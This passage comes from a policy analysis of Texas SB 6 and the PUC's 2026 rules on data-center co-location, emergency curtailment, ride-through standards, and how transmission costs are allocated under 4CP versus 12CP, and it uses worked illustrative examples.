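The PUC adopted this process as a rule, 16 TAC 25.205, on March 26, 2026. The rule forbids the parties to start a covered arrangement without the PUC's approval, according to McGinnis Lochridge's *Regulatory considerations for large loads co-locating with natural gas generation*.

### The Goodnight wind farm orders

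Less than a month later, on April 23, the PUC voted 5-0 to let the 265 MW Crusoe Load One data center draw power directly from an existing wind farm. One Texas regulator called it the "first of its kind" on the ERCOT grid, according to Webb's *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm* (2026). The PUC required the data center to be able to shut down within 30 minutes.

A second order in July set a stricter precedent. The developer Crusoe and the owner of the 265.5 MW Goodnight wind farm had applied on January 9 to add Crusoe Load Two, a 260 MW AI data center planned with Google in Armstrong County. In March, Crusoe transferred the project to Ensign Infrastructure. Together, Load One and Load Two would use about twice the wind farm's full output. The developers argued that because Load One was already required to shut down, requiring Load Two to cut its use as well would count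 the wind farm's capacity twice.

ERCOT replied that a developer could otherwise pair a huge data center with a small generator and keep most of the load running through an emergency. The PUC sided with ERCOT, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), which dates the order July 24. Utility Dive gives the date as July 23.

To illustrate the PUC's reasoning, suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW when an emergency starts. If only Load One shuts down, Load Two can absorb all 200 MW and take another 60 MW from the grid. If both shut down, the 200 MW reaches other customers, and the grid no longer has to supply the 60 MW. The 30-minute cut to Load Two therefore improves the grid's balance by 260 MW.

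The developers' argument is stronger on a still evening, when the wind farm would have nothing to send to the grid with or without the data centers. Load Two would still have to shut down completely, while a data center of the same size elsewhere might keep running until a backup order or firm load shed. The July order therefore requires more than returning the wind farm's lost output to the grid. The statute probably permits this, because it lists load reductions among the conditions the PUC may impose, separately from the duty to preserve dispatchable capacity.

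The order's other terms include:

- ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable", and the utility can disconnect Load Two with a physical breaker if necessary.
- Load Two can't sell demand cuts or other grid services through any ERCOT or utility program.
- The two local electric cooperatives leave Load Two out when they calculate how much load they must shed. Otherwise, a data center that was already off could increase the cuts they had to make elsewhere.
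- The owners must ask the PUC to review the conditions between three and five years after the order, and the conditions bind anyone who buys the wind farm or the data center.

Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, wrote on LinkedIn after the decision that co-location "now essentially requires full backup capacity", and later told Utility Dive that this meant enough to run without the grid for a meaningful length of time. Talley called this an "untested assumption" and said the case to watch was Amazon and Vistra's application for a data center campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, which was still pending in late July. A nuclear plant normally runs day and night, so taking its output away from the grid reduces supply even when the wind isn't blowing.

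### An emergency evening

Suppose that on a hot Monday in August 2028, ERCOT expects to be 3,000 MW short of power the following evening. Suppose too that the paid service is running by then and that the PUC has put the Goodnight terms on a data center beside a gas plant. The sequence might look like this:

| Time | Event | Remaining shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 7 p.m. | ERCOT gives 24 hours' notice to data centers that have sold it 240 MW of cuts | 3,000 MW |
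| Tuesday, 5:30 p.m. | ERCOT warns a 260 MW data center beside the gas plant that it will have to shut down | 3,000 MW |
| 6:30 p.m. | ERCOT orders the shutdown, which the data center has 30 minutes to complete | 3,000 MW |
| 7 p.m. | The paid cuts begin, and the gas plant sends the grid the 260 MW that its neighbor was using | 2,500 MW |
| 7:15 p.m. | ERCOT declares an energy emergency alert, deploys 2,100 MW of market services and warns sites with backup generators | 400 MW |
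| 8 p.m. | ERCOT has a utility order a 300 MW data center to run its generators or shut down | 100 MW |
| 8:30 p.m. | ERCOT orders firm load shed, and utilities cut 100 MW from neighborhoods and large customers | 0 MW |

The paid service, the co-location conditions and the backup order reduce the final cut from 900 MW to 100 MW. At 250 households per megawatt, the cut falls from the peak demand of 225,000 households to that of 25,000.

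SB 6 requires the backup order to come after the market services, but it doesn't set the exact timing of the co-location cut. If several power plants failed without warning on Tuesday afternoon, ERCOT couldn't give the 24 hours' notice that the paid service requires. The final cut would then be 340 MW, even if everything else worked as planned.

### Hard cases

A 60 MW data center that connects at transmission voltage in 2027 needs a firm load shed protocol, because section 39.170(a) has no minimum size. It is too small for the backup order, the paid service and the co-location review. If the PUC lowered its 75 MW threshold to 50 MW, the backup order and the co-location review would cover the data center, provided it met their other tests. It still couldn't join the paid service, because the statute itself sets that program's minimum at 75 MW.

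A 300 MW site with 120 MW of backup can cover only 40% of its demand. ERCOT can't order it to run its generators or use the backup provision to make it curtail, because both powers apply only to sites that pass the 50% test. The same is true of a site with no backup. A developer could avoid these orders by installing fewer generators, but it would give up protection against ordinary outages to avoid orders that might be rare. The site would still be subject to firm load shed if it connected at transmission voltage after 2025.

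A bitcoin mine that shuts down when prices rise can't sell its power cuts through the paid service. Prices usually climb before ERCOT runs short of power, so the mine will often be off already. If it keeps running and meets the other tests, the firm load shed and backup provisions apply to it as they would to a data center.

A data center that connected in 2025 doesn't need a firm load shed protocol under section 39.170(a). It can still lose power during firm load shed, but SB 6 doesn't require its utility to install the equipment to cut it off. The backup order has no cutoff date. It applies to customers covered by the PUC's connection standards, so a site that connected in 2025 could become subject to it by expanding in 2027. The law is unclear about whether the firm load shed protocol would then cover the whole site or only the added load.

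### Objections and replies

Crusoe objected in the Goodnight case that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and lose data. The PUC answered that ERCOT's needs took priority and that developers had accepted the risk in return for connecting sooner. That answer is fair to Crusoe, which chose co-location, but it doesn't apply to firm load shed, which can affect any customer that connects at transmission voltage after 2025 unless exempt. The better argument for firm load shed is that someone must lose power, and a data center with backup can usually bear an outage more easily than a household without it.

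Ensign also objected to the ban on selling demand cuts, saying it would deprive ERCOT of loads it could control when the grid was under stress. The PUC rejected the objection. It makes sense not to pay for a shutdown that ERCOT can already order for free, but the ban also stops ERCOT from buying smaller cuts earlier in the day that might prevent an emergency.

Backup orders could worsen air pollution, since many data centers use diesel generators and ERCOT could order many of them to run on the same evening. SB 6 doesn't authorize a customer to violate emissions limits or other environmental rules. If a data center's permit doesn't allow it to run its generators, it has to cut its load instead. People living nearby would still breathe the pollution that permits allow.

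The rules are also stricter for newer sites. A data center that connected in 2026 would need a firm load shed protocol, while an identical older site competing for the same customers would not. There is a case for sparing older sites, because their owners designed and financed them under different terms, but the exemption has no end date. The difference will matter less as new sites make up more of the demand.

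Future developers had little chance to argue against the Goodnight terms. The trade group Texas Competitive Power Advocates and the gas producer BKV argued in filings that the conditions could discourage co-location. PUC staff said the two lacked standing, and the final order didn't address their arguments. Section 39.169 limits participation in these cases to the PUC, ERCOT, the local utility and the parties to the deal. This keeps the 180-day process manageable but excludes the companies and consumers that a precedent may affect.

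### The ride-through standards

In July 2026, the PUC also approved standards for the opposite problem, in which data centers disconnect from the grid when ERCOT needs them to stay on. A lightning strike on a power line can make the voltage dip for a fraction of a second, and a data center's protective equipment may respond by switching the whole site to backup power. If many sites do this at once, supply suddenly far exceeds demand, which can push up the grid's frequency and cause power plants to trip offline. Staying connected through such a disturbance is called "ride-through."

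The PUC unanimously adopted the standards on July 9 to prevent cascading outages, according to Webb's *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (2026). A PUC staff member wrote that the danger grows with each new large computing load, DiGangi reported in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (2026).

A representative of an industry group told E&E News that compliance would cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per MW. For a 300 MW data center, that would be $150 million to $300 million, or 10 to 20 times the capacity fee that the PUC dropped from its connection rule. The group opposes the requirements, though it supports their aim of protecting reliability for residents.

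ERCOT proposed these standards, and SB 6 doesn't mention ride-through. Data centers and other large power users argue that ERCOT has no authority to regulate retail customers and that the PUC shouldn't have approved its proposal. E&E News reported that lawsuits could follow. A ruling against the standards on those grounds wouldn't necessarily weaken the four curtailment powers, because the legislature wrote those powers into SB 6.

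## How transmission costs are shared between large loads and other customers

A new data center adds to the cost of both the line and substation that connect its site to the grid and the network of high-voltage lines that every customer shares. PUC staff compare the connection to a driveway and the shared network to a highway. SB 6 requires large loads to contribute to the cost of their own connections, but it left the PUC to decide how to divide the cost of the shared network.

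### The cost of one connection

Under section 35.004(c-1), the PUC must ensure that a large load "contributes to the recovery" of what its utility spends to connect it. The statute doesn't set the share, so a rule that charged the load half the cost might comply. Under subsection (c-2), cooperatives and city-owned utilities that haven't opened their territory to retail competition must pass their "reasonable costs" of connection through to the large load, but they choose the method.

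In the signed text from the Texas Legislature, (c-1) applies only to interconnection agreements made on or after the law's effective date. A data center that signed on June 1, 2025, therefore owes nothing under (c-1), even if its utility builds the substation in 2027. The cutoff provision doesn't mention (c-2), so an otherwise identical data center served by a cooperative might have to pay.

Texas utilities have charged for connections in different ways, and some gave large customers an allowance toward the cost. PUC staff found that these differences made some territories more attractive to developers and left ratepayers across ERCOT covering costs they shouldn't, according to K&L Gates' *Request For Comments On Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026). *Now What?*, by the law firm Lloyd Gosselink, explains that the PUC had planned to carry out subsection (c-1)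 through its connection rule. The March version of that rule would have charged customers 100% of direct connection costs.

A separate proposal, which the PUC published in July 2026, takes the same line. The customer would pay cash for the wires and substation work, with no discount, and the utility couldn't charge those costs to anyone else, according to Masum (2026), in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*

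The harder problem is deciding which facilities count as part of a customer's connection. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposal for Publication* (2026) limits connection costs to facilities that physically join a customer, or a distinct set of customers, to the existing network. If a data center needs a new substation and ERCOT's batch study finds that a line 80 miles away also needs rebuilding, the data center pays for the substation, while all customers share the cost of the line.

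The PUC asked for comments on whether to widen the definition to include upgrades that a batch study recommends for a particular load. Governor Abbott's June directive that data centers fully fund the infrastructure needed to serve them seems to support the wider definition. PUC staff found the idea appealing but hard to administer, because an upgrade that one data center triggers will usually serve other customers too.

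### The postage stamp rate and 4CP

ERCOT's transmission owners recover the cost of the shared network through a "postage stamp" rate, which is the same however far the power travels. Each owner divides its approved annual cost by ERCOT's peak demand to get a rate per kilowatt, and every local utility pays every owner's rate. Customers in Houston therefore help pay for lines in West Texas.

Life:Powered (2026), an energy project of the conservative Texas Public Policy Foundation, puts the cost of the transmission lines planned for oil and gas operations and data centers in West Texas at nearly $14 billion. ERCOT has also proposed more than $18 billion of 765-kilovolt lines in the eastern half of the state. Together, the projects could add more than $3 billion a year to transmission charges.

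Texas divides the bill by the four coincident peak method, or 4CP. "Coincident" means that it measures each user's demand when the whole system peaks, not when the user's own demand is highest:

*User's share = user's average demand at ERCOT's June, July, August and September peaks ÷ ERCOT's average demand at those four peaks*

Each peak is a single 15-minute interval, so one hour of demand determines a user's share for a year.

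Transmission costs reach customers in three steps, which NRG (2025) set out in comments to the PUC. Transmission owners charge local utilities by 4CP. Investor-owned utilities then divide their share among customer classes, also by 4CP. Finally, households pay by the kilowatt-hour, while customers connected at transmission voltage pay according to their own demand at the four peaks. A crypto mine can therefore erase its charge by switching off during those peaks, while a household that turns off its air conditioner at the same times saves only the small charge on the electricity it didn't use.

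### Two 100 MW customers

Suppose the shared network costs $5.6 billion a year and the four summer peaks average 80,000 MW. Dividing the cost by that average gives a rate of $70 per kilowatt a year. Demand is usually lower outside summer, so suppose the peaks of all twelve months average 70,000 MW. Under 12CP, which uses the twelve-month average, the rate rises to $80 per kilowatt because the same cost is divided among fewer megawatts. These are round numbers for illustration, not ERCOT's current rates.

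The last column adds the minimum bill that the PUC proposed in July, assuming that the minimum applies to each customer and that each has contracted for 100 MW.

| 100 MW customer | Annual charge under 4CP | Under 12CP | Under 12CP with the proposed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center running flat | $7.0 million | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Crypto mine off at the four summer peaks | $0 | $5.3 million | $8.0 million |
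| Crypto mine off at all twelve peaks | $0 | $0 | $8.0 million |

The data center pays more under 12CP without using power any differently, because it uses as much in April as in August, while most other customers use less in April. The mine can still avoid the whole charge under 12CP, but its operator has to predict twelve peaks a year instead of four. The operator can't know in advance which interval will set a month's peak, so the mine may have to shut down on many more than twelve days.

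When the mine avoids its $7 million, the network's costs don't change, so other customers pay the difference. One mine raises their rate by only about 9 cents per kilowatt a year. If 4,000 MW of large loads avoided their charges too, other customers would pay $280 million more and their rate would rise by about 5%. The individual peaks that ERCOT had observed from all its approved large loads by January 2026 add up to roughly 4,000 MW, so $280 million is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what avoidance costs other customers today.

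### What SB 6 ordered and what PUC staff found

SB 6 left 4CP in place, but Section 6 of the act required the PUC to evaluate whether the method makes all loads contribute appropriately, whether alternatives such as seasonal peaks or longer intervals would work better, and how much of the cost should be "nonbypassable" (impossible for customers to avoid). The PUC had 90 days to start the evaluation and must amend its rules on wholesale charges by December 31, 2026. It also had to examine whether retail rates charge each class of customers for the costs that class causes.

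PUC staff opened the evaluation, Project 58484, on August 1, 2025, and issued a draft report on March 16, 2026. Many commenters agreed that 4CP needed changing, but there was little consensus on a replacement. According to K&L Gates, the draft recommended measuring demand at more peaks and over longer intervals, and imposing a minimum charge on large loads for 10 to 15 years. After that, ordinary growth in demand would presumably fill the new lines, and the large loads would go back to paying for what they used.

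Staff also found that households overpay because utilities update the percentages that divide transmission costs among customer classes only when they file a full rate case. If transmission-voltage customers accounted for 20% of a utility's peak at its last rate case and now account for 30%, they may still be paying 20% of the cost. Annual updates, which smart meters have made practical, would fix this even if Texas kept 4CP.

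In May, PUC staff outlined a minimum payment for certain large users, mostly data centers. Jessie Horn, a senior lawyer at the PUC, said the changes were meant to keep households and small businesses from paying a disproportionate share of the billions needed for upgrades (Webb, 2026, *Texas regulators pitch grid cost revamp for data centers*).

### The July 2026 proposal

The PUC took up its draft rule, Project 58000, on July 9 and published it in the Texas Register on July 24. Abbott released the agencies' reply to his June directive the same day, as Lopez (2026), in *Texas utility agencies say they're taking action to protect ratepayers*, reported. The draft would:

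- replace 4CP with 12CP, using the peak of each month from October through the following September
- measure each peak over 30 minutes
- require cooperatives and city-owned utilities outside the competitive retail market to give ERCOT meter data for each large load
- use connection fees and forfeited security to reduce what transmission owners collect from customers
- make utilities update their class percentages every year

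The provision on fees and security has since lost much of its purpose. Most of the money would have come through the connection rule. That rule no longer includes a non-refundable fee, as DiGangi reported, and it returns the balance of a departing customer's security. The PUC presumably has to rewrite this part of the July proposal to match.

Under the proposed large load tariffs, a large load would pay a minimum transmission bill based on its contracted peak demand, the amount of power it has asked its utility to be ready to deliver. Billing would start when that capacity became available, even if the customer wasn't using any power yet, and the minimum would apply for at least 20 years. At an illustrative rate of $80 per kilowatt per year, a 100 MW data center would owe at least $160 million over 20 years.

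A data center with access to 100 MW from 2028, 200 MW from 2030 and its full 300 MW from 2032 would owe $8 million, $16 million and $24 million a year from those dates, even if the building stood empty. A developer holding four spare 300 MW sites would eventually owe $96 million a year for them, far more than the cost of tying up refundable deposits. But it could avoid those bills by withdrawing before the capacity was ready, so the charge does less to clear the queue early on. Collecting the charge for 20 years may also be difficult if the customer is a shell company with no other assets.

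This would restore by rule something close to the minimum charge that the Senate removed from SB 6. The charge in the introduced bill applied to customers of any size, but only if they were served behind the meter. The July version covers only large loads, but it includes those without their own generators and starts from their full contracted demand instead of a percentage of it. Opponents could argue that the legislature considered a minimum charge and rejected it. The PUC can answer that the signed law required it to consider which costs should be nonbypassable.

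The proposal's minimum bill would not apply to every large load. The proposal defines a large load customer as one subject to the new connection standards, so a crypto mine that connected in 2023 and hasn't asked to expand would move to 12CP without a minimum bill. A new 60 MW mine would also have no minimum bill.

The PUC asked whether the minimum should shrink over time, last longer than 20 years or vary with the customer's size. It also asked whether data centers and crypto mines should get separate rates from other large loads, and what the legal basis would be. State law forbids unreasonably discriminatory rates, and a steel mill and a data center that both draw 200 MW around the clock may need the same lines.

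The proposal's impact statement lists no "probable economic cost" for those who must comply. That is hard to reconcile with 20 years of minimum bills, unless the statement covers only utilities' costs.

The PUC doesn't appear to have adopted the rule in any form by early December 2026. The statutory deadline covers only wholesale charges, so the PUC could adopt 12CP by December 31 and leave the minimum bill for later.

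### Whether avoiding peaks is free-riding

PUC staff think large loads that avoid the peaks mostly shift costs to other customers. Even a customer that uses nothing at the peaks is likely to need substantial new lines, because it draws its full load during the rest of the year. Staff also argue that 4CP rewards cuts at the wrong times. It doesn't cover winter, when ERCOT can run short. In summer, prices now tend to be highest in the evening, as solar output fades, rather than when total demand peaks. A mine could earn its whole discount by shutting down in the late afternoon and be running again when power was scarcest, although high prices would give it another reason to stay off.

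Crypto miners see their flexibility as a benefit to the grid, and the Texas Blockchain Council argues this in its policy platform. If 1,000 MW of mines reliably switch off at the system peak, ERCOT needs less generation at that moment and may need fewer shared transmission lines. A minimum bill based on contracted demand would remove the incentive to switch off to reduce transmission charges. A mine that had to pay for 100 MW anyway would save nothing on transmission by switching off, and might keep running through a peak unless energy prices were high enough to stop it.

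NRG told the PUC that residential customers shouldn't bear more than their fair share. REPAIR, a group made up of Base Power, Octopus Energy and Tesla's retail arm, wants smaller customers to be able to save by avoiding peaks too. Its *Comments of Retail Electric Providers for Affordable Innovative Rates* estimates that this reform would return more than $250 a year per residential customer under either 4CP or 12CP. Base Power and Tesla also supply home batteries, which the reform would make more valuable. Some of the saving would have to come from other customers, unless lower peaks allowed Texas to build fewer lines.

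The staff's argument is right for existing lines, because a customer that switches off shifts their cost to others without reducing it. Switching off can reduce the cost of future lines only if ERCOT can count on the lower demand when it decides what to build. It can't safely do so under 4CP, because the customer is free to keep running whenever that is worth more than the discount. A mine that accepts binding curtailment in exchange for an earlier connection gives planners a more reliable reduction in demand, so it has a better claim to a lower bill.

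The PUC asked about a compromise in which the minimum would be a weighted average of contracted demand and actual demand at the twelve peaks. With equal weights, a 100 MW mine that avoided every peak would pay for 50 MW, or $4 million a year in the example. That would preserve some incentive to switch off at the peaks but would still give a discount for cuts that ERCOT couldn't rely on. Limiting the discount to customers with a binding duty to curtail would match charges more closely to the cost of new lines.
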